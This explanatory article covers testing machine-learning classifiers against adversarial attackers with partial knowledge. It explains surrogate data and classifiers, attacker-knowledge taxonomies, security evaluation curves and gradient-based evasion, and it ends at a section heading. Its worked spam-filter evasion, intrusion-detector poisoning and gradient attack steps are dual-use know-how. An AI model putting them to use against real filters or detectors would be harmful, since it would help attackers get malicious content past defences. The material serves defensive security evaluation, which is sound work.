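# Testing the security of classifiers when the attacker knows only part of the system: surrogate data and surrogate classifiers

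## Why ordinary accuracy tests do not measure security

Security evaluation measures how well a machine-learning classifier performs when someone deliberately alters the samples it has to judge. Spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors all face attackers who gain from a wrong verdict and change their methods to get one. An evaluator therefore simulates their attacks, preferably before deployment, and counts how many get through. Most of the attacks discussed here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes a sample so that the trained classifier mislabels it.

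The outcome of such a test depends heavily on what the simulated attacker knows. Someone with a copy of the trained filter can compute the most damaging changes directly, but most real attackers have no copy and must work from an approximation. Surrogate data are the samples such an attacker collects in place of the training data he cannot see. A surrogate classifier is a model he trains on those samples. He works out an attack on this model and then tries it on the real target.

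### Scores, thresholds and gradients

A binary classifier sorts samples into two classes, here legitimate and malicious. Software first turns each email or program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe it. In a simple spam filter, each number is 1 if a particular word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. These lists can be long. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extracted almost 290,000 features from 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand.

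Training produces a discriminant function g(x), which gives every feature vector x a continuous score. For a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum,

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀,

and the learning algorithm sets the weights w from the training data. A word typical of spam gets a positive weight, a word typical of ordinary correspondence a negative one. A threshold turns the score into a label: below 0 the sample counts as legitimate, otherwise as malicious.

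A false positive, or false alarm, is a legitimate sample labelled malicious, and a false negative is a malicious sample labelled legitimate. Moving the classifier's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Lowd and Meek set their thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate test mail. They attributed this high rate partly to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers.

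The gradient of g at a point x gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so an attacker who wants a lower score moves the opposite way. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message, so the best words to add or disguise are those with the largest weights in absolute value. In a nonlinear classifier such as a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker has to recompute it as x changes.

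### The assumption behind cross-validation

Designers usually estimate a classifier's future performance by testing it on data held back from training. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the collected samples into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has served once as the test set. Bootstrapping draws the training and test sets from the same collection by random resampling. Both methods rely on stationarity, the assumption that samples in operation will follow the same distribution as the collected samples. This assumption is often close enough to true when nobody benefits from the classifier's errors.

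An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption by changing the data in response to the classifier. Data also shift for innocent reasons (the topics of legitimate mail drift over the years, for example), and some learning algorithms can track such drift. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that these algorithms do not solve the problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not as a function of the classifier. Spammers change their messages in response to what a filter blocks, and mail collected before the filter went into service cannot include those changes.

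In the same work, Dalvi and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter, a standard spam classifier that treats words as independent of one another, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Under tenfold cross-validation, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of about 96.7%. They then let a simulated spammer who knew the filter completely add up to 20 words to each spam message, and the filter missed all 481. False alarms stayed at 2 because the spammer could not alter other people's mail, so overall accuracy was still 83.3% even though the filter caught no spam. A spammer who could only replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms got 408 messages through.

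The same problem occurs outside text classification. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) examined an identity check that combines a face score with a fingerprint score. At a setting that admitted 90% of genuine users, ordinary testing, which covered only impostors who made no attempt at forgery, put the chance of admitting an impostor at 1 in 1,000. The chance rose to 10% with a perfect copy of the client's face and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Designers often expect such a combination to be safer than either part because an impostor should have to forge both. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

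### Patching after the attack, or simulating it first

Image spam shows what happens when spammers and filter designers each wait for the other's move before responding. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where text-only filters could not detect it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) recounts how filter designers responded by running character recognition on suspect pictures and compiling signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to each picture, which defeated both measures. Researchers next trained classifiers on visual features of the images, and these classifiers could tell spam pictures from photographs and plots quite accurately.

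Image spam later declined, though nobody is sure why. The classifiers may have helped, but pictures also took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send. If spammers had kept trying to evade the classifiers, they could have imitated the colours and composition of legitimate images, but their files would have been even larger.

This is a reactive arms race, in which the attacker studies the current defence and finds a way round it, and the designer then collects the new samples and retrains the classifier or adds features that detect them. A spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" gets through until the filter learns "che4p" as a spam word, and then he needs another spelling. The designer fixes the classifier only after some damage has been done, and each fix covers only the trick already seen.

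In a proactive arms race, the designer acts as both attacker and defender before deployment. The designer identifies likely attacks, simulates them, measures the harm, adds countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeats the process on the revised design. Dalvi and colleagues did a version of this by building a filter to counter their simulated spammer, who added words to messages. Misses fell from 481 to 93 and false alarms from 2 to none. These results somewhat overstate the filter's security, because the spammer used exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter.

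Proactive design cannot anticipate every attack, but it is meant to make each new step require more time, skill and money from the attacker, so that the classifier stays useful for longer. However, Biggio and colleagues note that in certain abstract models a reactive learner can compete with a proactive one.

### Security by design and security by obscurity

A designer can also try to slow the attacker by hiding details such as the word list, the weights or the training mail. Relying on such secrets is called security by obscurity. Security by design means building the system to withstand attack even if the attacker learns how it works, and having a good reason for any secret that remains.

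In 2002, Paul Graham, a leading advocate of statistical spam filtering, made a plausible argument that spammers could not effectively dilute their messages with innocent-looking words (recalled in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). They would need words that occur unusually often in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. Those words differ for each person, and a spammer would have no way of knowing them.

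Graham-Cumming, who worked on the filter POPFile, tested the idea and presented the results in 2004. When he added random words to spam, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He then sent a single user 10,000 messages padded with random words, each containing a web bug, a remote image whose download shows the sender that the message got through. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through, and this gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the original filter.

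The second filter was effectively a surrogate classifier. Graham-Cumming judged the attack impractical, and it fails if the mail program blocks remote images. Still, he recovered the user's private vocabulary, or enough of it, without access to the filter or the user's mail.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives a more general reason to doubt the value of hiding the training set. An attacker usually knows something about the problem already, and so knows part of what the training data must contain. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in security.

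### The security evaluation curve

A classifier's performance under attack depends on how much the attacker may change each sample. Evaluators therefore repeat the test with a growing attack budget, the largest change allowed to a sample, and plot the error or evasion rate against it. This plot, called a security evaluation curve, gives the result of the ordinary accuracy test at a budget of zero.

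Suppose two linear filters, A and B, have the same false-alarm rate and score the same ten spam messages. Each filter misses any message that scores below 0. Filter A gives the messages scores of −1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so it misses one. Filter B gives them −1, −1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so it misses two. The attacker can add innocent words to a message and adds the most effective ones first. Filter A has learned to rely on a few strong words, so the first added word lowers a score by 3, the second by 2 and the third by 1. In filter B, every innocent word lowers the score by 1.

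| Words added | Spam missed by A | Spam missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Classifier A looks better on the accuracy test, but it does worse than the other classifier once the attacker adds one word, and with three added words it catches nothing. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) show the same kind of reversal for two hypothetical classifiers to warn that the more accurate one may be less robust.

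Real filters can differ in this way even when ordinary testing gives no reason to choose between them. Biggio and colleagues compared eight candidate spam filters. Four were support vector machines and four used logistic regression, with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained all eight on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 in chronological order. Without an attack, the eight performed very similarly. A simulated spammer with full knowledge of each filter then added or disguised words in order of weight. Detection fell to zero for every filter once he could change between 30 and 50 words, but it fell at very different speeds. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly best however many words he could change.

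Such a curve applies only to the attack used to produce it. A stronger attack, or one with different rules about what the attacker may change, produces a different curve and may change the ranking of the classifiers.

### Where the method came from

Dalvi and colleagues gave the first systematic treatment in 2004. They described classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains, and computed the adversary's lowest-cost successful change to a message. They assumed that each player knew all of the other's parameters, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. In a later round of experiments, they relaxed this assumption slightly by having the adversary train his own naive Bayes model on the actual classifier's outputs and attack that model instead.

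A year later Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by experiment. Their attacker sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones the filter blocks. He tries to find a message that passes with as few changes as possible, not to reconstruct the whole classifier. More than half of the runs that found a usable starting point ended within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes.

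In 2006, Barreno and colleagues widened the subject from spam to learning systems in general. They grouped attacks by whether they tamper with training or exploit a finished classifier, and by whether they let malicious samples in or make the system unusable. One question they left open was which attacks remain possible for someone who knows nothing about the system.

The surrogate method in its present form comes mostly from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy. Biggio and Roli trace it to a puzzling result from 2013. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples when the classifier was nonlinear. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the classifier. The Cagliari group thought that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.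 The group instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear score, and evaded both support vector machines and neural networks. It also showed that an attacker without the trained model could train a surrogate on separately collected data, and that attacks on the surrogate usually worked on the target.

Their general framework for security evaluation appeared in 2014, the same year that work on image-recognition networks popularized the term "adversarial examples" for such manipulated inputs. An evaluator using the framework first states assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then derives the attack from them.

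## Specifying the attacker: goal, knowledge and capability

Most researchers who tested classifiers before 2014 devised a procedure for one application, one classifier and one attack, which was hard to reuse on a different system. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method that would apply to many systems. They assume a rational attacker, who pursues his goal as well as his knowledge and his control over the data allow. Once an evaluator has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem and depends less on the evaluator's ingenuity.

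### The goal

An attacker's goal is defined by the kind of harm and by whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate. In an integrity violation, malicious samples get past the classifier while the system otherwise works normally. In an availability violation, legitimate users lose access to the service, for instance because a filter starts blocking their mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. A targeted attacker cares about a few particular samples, such as one email that must reach its recipient, whereas an indiscriminate attacker will accept any that get through. These categories come from the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues and its later extensions.

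The evaluator then expresses the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise or minimise. A spammer who wants as much spam as possible to arrive maximises the share of spam that the filter labels legitimate. An attacker trying to recover a particular client's fingerprint from the responses of an identity check might minimise the number of queries needed.

If a classifier has more than two classes, the description of the attacker's goal must also specify whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label, which Biggio and Roli call an error-specific attack, or any wrong label, which they call error-generic. This distinction is unnecessary with two classes because a malicious sample has only one wrong label. Many papers on image recognition call error-specific attacks "targeted", which is easily confused with the older meaning of that term.

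### Knowledge and capability

The 2014 framework divides the attacker's knowledge by component:

- (k.i) the training data;
- (k.ii) the feature set, such as the list of words a spam filter checks;
- (k.iii) the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces;
- (k.iv) the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear filter;
- (k.v) any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it returns for samples the attacker submits.

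Biggio and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that little of this can stay fully secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how to copy a model by querying it, is similarly cautious and usually assumes that the attacker knows as much about the task as the model's designer does. In its example, an attacker uses part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a model trained on a billion private, labelled images.

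Capability is the attacker's control over the data. The evaluator first specifies (c.i) whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the samples that the trained classifier classifies. Attacks on training data are called causative, or poisoning, attacks. All others, including evasion, are called exploratory. The evaluator also specifies (c.ii) whether the attacker can alter the class priors, meaning the proportions of legitimate and malicious samples, (c.iii) how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and (c.iv) which features the attacker can change and by how much. Restrictions on features depend on the application. For example, malware must still run after it is modified, and some features are so closely correlated that changing one changes another.

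The assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability determine the attack strategy, which consists of the class proportions under attack, the share of each class's samples that the attacker manipulates, and how the attacker changes the features of those samples.

### From the attacker to a test set

An evaluator now needs data that look as they would under this attack. Let Y be a sample's class, L for legitimate or M for malicious, and X its feature vector. Biggio and colleagues add a third variable, A, which is T (true) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and F (false) if not. Their model of the data is

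p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A).

The three factors correspond to the three parts of the strategy: p(Y) gives the class proportions, p(A|Y) the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X|Y, A) the features. Within one class, the features follow a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y).

As in cross-validation, the evaluator assumes stationarity for whatever the attacker does not change. Unmodified samples follow the distribution of the data collected during design, and the class proportions match those data if the attacker cannot alter them. The evaluator specifies the model separately for training and test data because an attack may affect only one of them.

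Suppose that half of 10,000 test emails are spam and that the attacker manipulates 40% of the spam. The test set then contains, on average, 5,000 legitimate messages, 3,000 ordinary spam messages and 2,000 attack samples. If the filter catches 95% of the ordinary spam but only 20% of the attack samples, it detects 3,250 of the 5,000 spam messages, or 65%. If all the spam were manipulated, it would detect 20%. The assumed value of p(A=T|Y=M), here 0.4, can therefore affect the measured detection rate as much as the attack itself does.

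To build the test set, the evaluator draws a class from p(Y), then a value of A from p(A|Y), then a feature vector from p(X|Y, A), and repeats this until the set is large enough. The evaluator usually has no formula for the distribution of attack samples' features, so they keep a pool of samples for each combination of class and manipulation and draw from it with replacement. The unmanipulated samples come from the collected data, and the manipulated ones come from a simulated attack. Any existing technique for simulating attack samples can be used, including the older application-specific methods.

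Some attacks need small adjustments to this procedure. If the simulation makes only one altered version of each malicious sample, the pool cannot hold more distinct attack samples than there were original malicious samples. In some poisoning attacks, each new sample depends on the current training set, so the evaluator has to generate the attack samples one at a time.

For each attack scenario of interest, the designer specifies the attacker, translates the attacker's strategy into the three distributions, builds the training and test sets, and measures performance in the usual way, averaging over the data splits if cross-validation is used.

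### The spam filter worked through

The comparison of eight spam filters described earlier was the first of three demonstrations of this procedure. In it, a designer has to choose how many words to use as features and whether to use a linear support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression, two linear classifiers that set their weights by different criteria.

The simulated spammer wants to get as much spam as possible past the filter, which is an indiscriminate integrity violation. He knows the words the filter uses, the type of decision function, its weights and its threshold. He doesn't need the training data or feedback from the filter, because he can already compute the score of any message. He can manipulate every spam message but no legitimate one, and he cannot change the proportion of spam. In each spam message he may insert "good" words typical of legitimate mail or disguise "bad"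 words typical of spam, up to a total of n_max words.

Inserting a word changes its feature from 0 to 1, and disguising one changes it from 1 to 0. For a message x, the spammer looks for the altered message x′ that solves

minimise g(x′) = Σ wᵢx′ᵢ + w₀, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max.

The second sum counts the changed words. The spammer can solve the problem without a search, because each word contributes independently to a linear filter's score. The spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight, inserting missing words that have negative weights and disguising present words that have positive weights, and stops after n_max changes.

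For example, suppose a filter gives "cheap" a weight of 2.0, "meeting" −1.5, "pills" 1.2 and "regards" −0.6, with w₀ = −0.8. A message containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 2.4. Disguising "cheap" lowers the score to 0.4, but the filter still classifies the message as spam. Inserting "meeting" lowers the score to −1.1, and the message passes. A third change, disguising "pills", would lower the score to −2.3.

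The spammer makes as many changes as he is allowed, even after the message has crossed the threshold. For a linear filter, the best altered message is then the same at every threshold, so the designer can test the filter at many false-alarm rates with one set of attack samples.

Biggio and colleagues took their 20,000 messages from a public collection of about 75,000 compiled for the 2007 TREC spam evaluation. They chose the words by information gain, a measure of how much a word's presence or absence reveals about the class. The attack does not change the training data, so they trained the filters on the original messages. In the test data they set p(A=T|Y=M) to 1 and p(A=T|Y=L) to 0, so every spam message was an attack sample and no legitimate message was.

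They measured performance by the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, counting only false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Higher rates matter little because users mind losing legitimate mail much more than receiving some spam. The measure runs from 0 to 0.1, where 0 means the filter detects no spam at any of those false-alarm rates.

Logistic regression with 20,000 words resisted the attack best. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the other seven filters, so the designer loses no accuracy by choosing it. Its advantage may come from a more even spread of weights, which forces a spammer to change more words for the same effect. Biggio and Roli describe several defences from before 2010 that relied on this idea.

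The simulation favours the attacker through two simplifications. It treats all changes as equally easy, although a real spammer would probably find it easier to add 30 innocent words than to disguise 30 words and keep the message readable. It also edits feature vectors instead of actual emails.

### The same framework with other attackers

The other two demonstrations covered the identity check combining face and fingerprint scores, whose results appear above, and a network intrusion detector. Their attackers differ from the spammer in what they want, know and control.

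| | Spam filter | Identity check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get any spam through | Pass as one particular client | Get any intrusions through |
| Attacker knows | Features, kind of decision function, weights, threshold | The client's identity and which traits the system checks | Features, and that the detector learns from one class only |
| Attacker controls | Malicious test samples | Malicious test samples | Malicious samples added to the training data |
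| p(A=T\|Y=M) in training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p(A=T\|Y=M) in testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like from network packets collected during operation, and raises an alarm when a packet is unusual. It represents each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. An attacker can therefore take a packet from a planned intrusion, shuffle its bytes so that it does no damage, and send it while the detector is collecting training data. The detector learns to treat that mix of bytes as normal and later raises no alarm at the real intrusion.

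The designer in this example has to set a parameter, γ, that controls how tightly the model of normal traffic fits individual training packets. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than γ = 0.01. It gave worse results once attack packets made up about 1% of the training set, whereas performance with γ = 0.01 barely changed until they exceeded 30%. The tighter fit at γ = 0.5 creates a small region of "normal" traffic around each injected packet, and the matching intrusions fall inside it. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01, despite its slightly lower accuracy without an attack, unless the designer thinks that an attacker could never inject even 1%.

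The attackers in these two examples know little about the classifier and don't need to know more. The impostor copies a client's face or fingerprint and the intruder copies a mix of bytes, so neither has to use the classifier's parameters. The spammer's attack does require the classifier's weights. If he doesn't know them, he must estimate them, and an evaluator simulating his attack must specify what information the spammer can use for the estimate.

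### A shorthand for what the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X is the feature set, f is the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises in training), and w is the trained parameters. A hat marks a component that the attacker has to estimate or replace.

| Case | Knowledge | What the attacker has to replace |
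|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | Nothing |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Training data and parameters |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Training data, algorithm and parameters |
| "Zero" knowledge | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | All four |

When only the data is surrogate, the attacker knows, for example, that the target is a linear SVM with a certain word list. He collects similar emails and trains his own linear SVM on them to get estimated weights ŵ. If he does not know the algorithm either, he also has to choose one for his surrogate. In either case he solves the same optimisation problem as an attacker with perfect knowledge, but with the surrogate's parameters in place of the target's.

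The surrogate-learner case also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it hard to attack directly. For example, decision trees have no usable gradient, so the attacker may prefer to attack a smoother model and then test the resulting attack on the tree.

Biggio and Roli argue that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on, much as Barreno and colleagues had argued. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. If the detector classifies programs by their behavior when run, adding code that never executes will not change the result. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels.

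The notation omits feedback, which was the fifth component in 2014, although an attacker who can submit queries may learn much more than one who cannot. The hat also does not show how good the attacker's knowledge is, so D̂ can stand for either a hundred old emails or a hundred thousand recent ones.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) treat several of these components as matters of degree: the quality of the attacker's data, its overlap with the training set, how closely the two distributions match, how closely the surrogate imitates the target's behaviour, and how similar the two architectures are. They expect attacks to transfer better as each improves. They also point out that one attacker can add to another's knowledge. Someone who has queried a model many times to find a single successful attack sample usually discards the model's other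 answers, but could sell them to someone training a surrogate. An evaluator who assumes that queries are too expensive for any one attacker may therefore overestimate the model's security.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge by colour, with terms such as white-box and black-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, aims to standardise these and other terms. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. The definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about any defences and designs the attack around them. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query the model.

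Grey-box attacks cover the range between white-box and black-box. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. The attacker may also have data distributed identically to the training data and know the feature representation. Vassilev and colleagues consider knowledge of the features important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where software extracts features before training. For finer distinctions, they refer to an earlier framework by Octavian Suciu and colleagues.

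The taxonomy treats query access as a capability, along with control over training data, test data, the model and the source code, and limits on the control of labels. The 2014 framework treated feedback as knowledge. Either classification can work, but an evaluator who mixes them may count queries twice or leave them out.

Grey-box attackers also differ widely in strength. For an evasion attack, someone who has the model and its parameters but not the training data is practically as dangerous as someone who has everything, because he can compute any score or gradient. This is why the training data made no difference to the simulated spammer. An attacker who knows only the architecture has to train a surrogate first.

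Researchers also label the same attacker differently. Biggio and Roli classify someone who knows the features but has to replace the data, algorithm and parameters as grey-box. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), a group that includes Biggio and Roli, use the same tuple, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* but call the attack black-box. They assume that the attacker makes no queries, which they consider the most realistic assumption. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on systems that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, also uses "black-box" for surrogate data and a surrogate model, and one of its grey-box attackers knows the model but lacks the data. The NIST taxonomy is not entirely consistent. Its grey-box definition fits an attacker with identically distributed data and known features,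 but the taxonomy lists transfer from another model among the black-box methods.

In some papers, "black-box" and "grey-box" describe the attacker's access to the defence rather than to the classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence that compresses images to remove adversarial changes. Its black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists but may use the classifier's gradients, which would count as white-box access in most other papers. Its grey-box attacker can run images through the defence but cannot compute gradients through it. A result against a "black-box attack" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which components the attacker had.

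### Ranking attackers by what they can find out

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) propose a more formal scheme. They represent each source of information as an "information extraction oracle", which the attacker queries to get a defined output. One oracle returns the model's parameters, another its scores for a submitted image, and another only the predicted label. An oracle can also track how many queries the attacker has left, so the scheme includes feedback, which the tuple leaves out.

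Oracles can then be ranked. Roughly, one oracle dominates another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second's output from the first's. The parameters dominate the scores, since anyone with the parameters can run the model. The scores dominate the labels, because the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Knowing the exact architecture likewise dominates having a list of possible ones. But an attacker cannot work out the architecture from a label alone, or the label from the architecture alone, so neither dominates the other. This gives a partial order, in which some attackers are clearly stronger than others and some pairs cannot be compared.

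Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the attacker's information into four categories: model, data, training and defence. They divide data into the actual training set, other samples from the same distribution, and samples from elsewhere. Training information can be the exact procedure or a partial fact about it, such as the loss function. Knowledge of a defence ranges from its exact parameters to a list of defences that might be in use.

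An attack can be described as a game of the kind common in cryptography. The defender trains a model and may have a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker uses his oracles to produce a sample and checks it against his own version of the detector, which may differ from the real one. He wins only if the sample passes the real detector and the model then mislabels it. The evaluator therefore has to state what the attacker knows about both the model and the limits on his changes.

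For example, Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the scheme to a well-known paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack. That paper reports several "black-box" attacks, which use independently trained copies of the network or similar networks. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum's table, these attackers have the original training data and training procedure. They lack little except the network's parameters, and know far more than a spammer who collects his own emails.

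Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 attack papers published from 2022 onwards and selected 20 for closer study. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker in the best transfer attack had the training data and a list of possible architectures, and knew the loss function and optimiser. The attack made undefended models mislabel 92.6% of images on average, about 7 percentage points less than the best attack by someone who had the models' parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, provided the attacker has good information about the data and the training.

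Their evidence for the importance of training data is weaker. It rests mainly on a transfer attack that used unrelated data and reached only 47.2%, but that attack was aimed at a custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the result unreliable for comparison. The attacks they compare differ in algorithm, target and sometimes budget as well as in the attacker's knowledge, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of any one piece of information. Results on defended models are also scarce. The transfer attack that reached 92.6% averaged 42.5% on five defended CIFAR-10 models, and only 21.6% on one that Madry and colleagues had trained on attack samples. That model already mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered images.

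The survey is more convincing about the assumptions researchers leave out. Most of the transfer attacks train their surrogates with the target's own training function, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that the papers don't list this among the attacker's assumptions. A designer who reads such a paper may conclude that an outsider could carry out the attack, when the simulated attacker had inside information.

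## Attacks with perfect knowledge and the bound they give

An attacker who has the trained classifier can compute its score for any sample, so he only has to search for a good one. He starts from a malicious sample x⁰, such as a working piece of malware, and looks for the altered version with the lowest score:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The function d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample, and d_max, the attack budget, is the most he can change it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues stated the problem in this form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013) and solved it with a method that works for any classifier whose score has a gradient. The spammer's problem in the previous section is a special case in which the classifier is linear and d counts changed words.

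The distance should reflect how hard the changes are for the attacker to make. Common choices are the Euclidean distance, the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all features) and the largest change to any single feature. The application usually adds other constraints. For example, pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, and if an attacker can add objects to a file but can't remove any without corrupting it, some features can only increase. The samples that satisfy all the constraints make up the feasible set.

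### A linear example

Suppose that g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 and the attacker starts at x⁰ = (2, 1), where the score is 4. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a Euclidean budget, his best direction is −w/5 = (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance. He reaches the boundary after 4/5 = 0.8 units, so any budget above 0.8 lets him evade.

With d_max = 1, the best sample is (1.4, 0.2), which scores −1. No sample within that distance scores lower, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a move of length r changes the score by at most 5r. An attacker who had estimated the weights as (4, 3) would move in a slightly different direction and lower the score by only 4.8 per unit of distance.

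The budget the attacker needs depends on how distance is measured. Under a Manhattan budget, he changes only x₂, gains 4 per unit and needs a budget of 1. If the budget limits each feature separately, he changes both features, gains 7 per unit and needs only 4/7, or about 0.57. Budgets measured in different distances therefore can't be compared by their numerical values alone.

### Why the attacker does not stop at the boundary

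Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker uses his whole budget to make the score as low as possible, even though any score below 0 gets the sample through. They assume this because a sample that scores −0.01 fails if the designer tightens the threshold even slightly. A low score also leaves a margin for error when the attacker has had to estimate g.

Much of the work on image recognition since 2014 instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. This is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is, which was the original purpose. Biggio and Roli consider the belief that attack samples should be minimally perturbed to be the main misconception about evasion attacks, since a real attacker has no reason to change a sample less than his budget allows.

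The two problems are closely related. A sample can evade within a given budget exactly when its smallest successful change fits that budget, so a full list of smallest changes would give the same security evaluation curve at a threshold of 0. Their average would not, because an average distance of 5 could mean that every sample needs a change of 5, or that half need 1 and half need 9. At a budget of 2, no samples would evade in the first case and half would in the second.

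### The gradient-descent algorithm

The algorithm minimises an objective F(x), which for now is just g(x). Its inputs are the starting sample x⁰, a step size t and a small tolerance δ.

1. Set the step counter m to 0.
2. Increase m by 1.
3. Compute the gradient of F at the current sample xᵐ⁻¹ and rescale it to length 1.
4. Move a distance t in the opposite direction to get xᵐ.
5. If xᵐ is further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the boundary of the feasible set.
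6. Return to step 2 unless the last move improved F by less than δ. In that case stop and return xᵐ.

The published pseudocode stops the search when F(xᵐ) − F(xᵐ⁻¹) < δ. Taken literally, this would end the search at the first step that lowers F, because the left side is then negative. The sensible reading is that the search stops when a step lowers F by less than δ.

In the linear example, with t = 0.3 and d_max = 1, the first three steps lower the score from 4 to 2.5, then 1, then −0.5. The fourth step ends at (1.28, 0.04), which is 1.2 units from the start. Projection moves it back along the same line to (1.4, 0.2), the true optimum. A fifth step would overshoot and be projected back to the same point, so the search stops.

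For a Euclidean budget, projection means shrinking the total change x − x⁰ until its length is d_max. Clipping enforces limits on single features. A pixel that has reached 1.1 goes back to 1, and a count that may only increase goes back to its original value if the step took it below that value.

The gradient depends on the classifier. For a linear one it is w everywhere. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a sample by its closeness to stored training samples xᵢ, called support vectors:

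g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious support vector and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is a positive weight, and γ sets how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance. Differentiating gives

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves the sample away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, and nearby support vectors usually have the most influence. If γ is large and no support vector is near, every term in the gradient is almost zero, so the attacker gets hardly any guidance.

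Neural networks can have the same problem for a different reason. If a network uses a sigmoid function to keep its output g between 0 and 1, the chain rule adds a factor of g(1 − g) to the gradient, which is about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 doesn't solve the problem, because each step still barely changes the output, so the stopping rule can end the search almost immediately.

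### Features that change in whole steps

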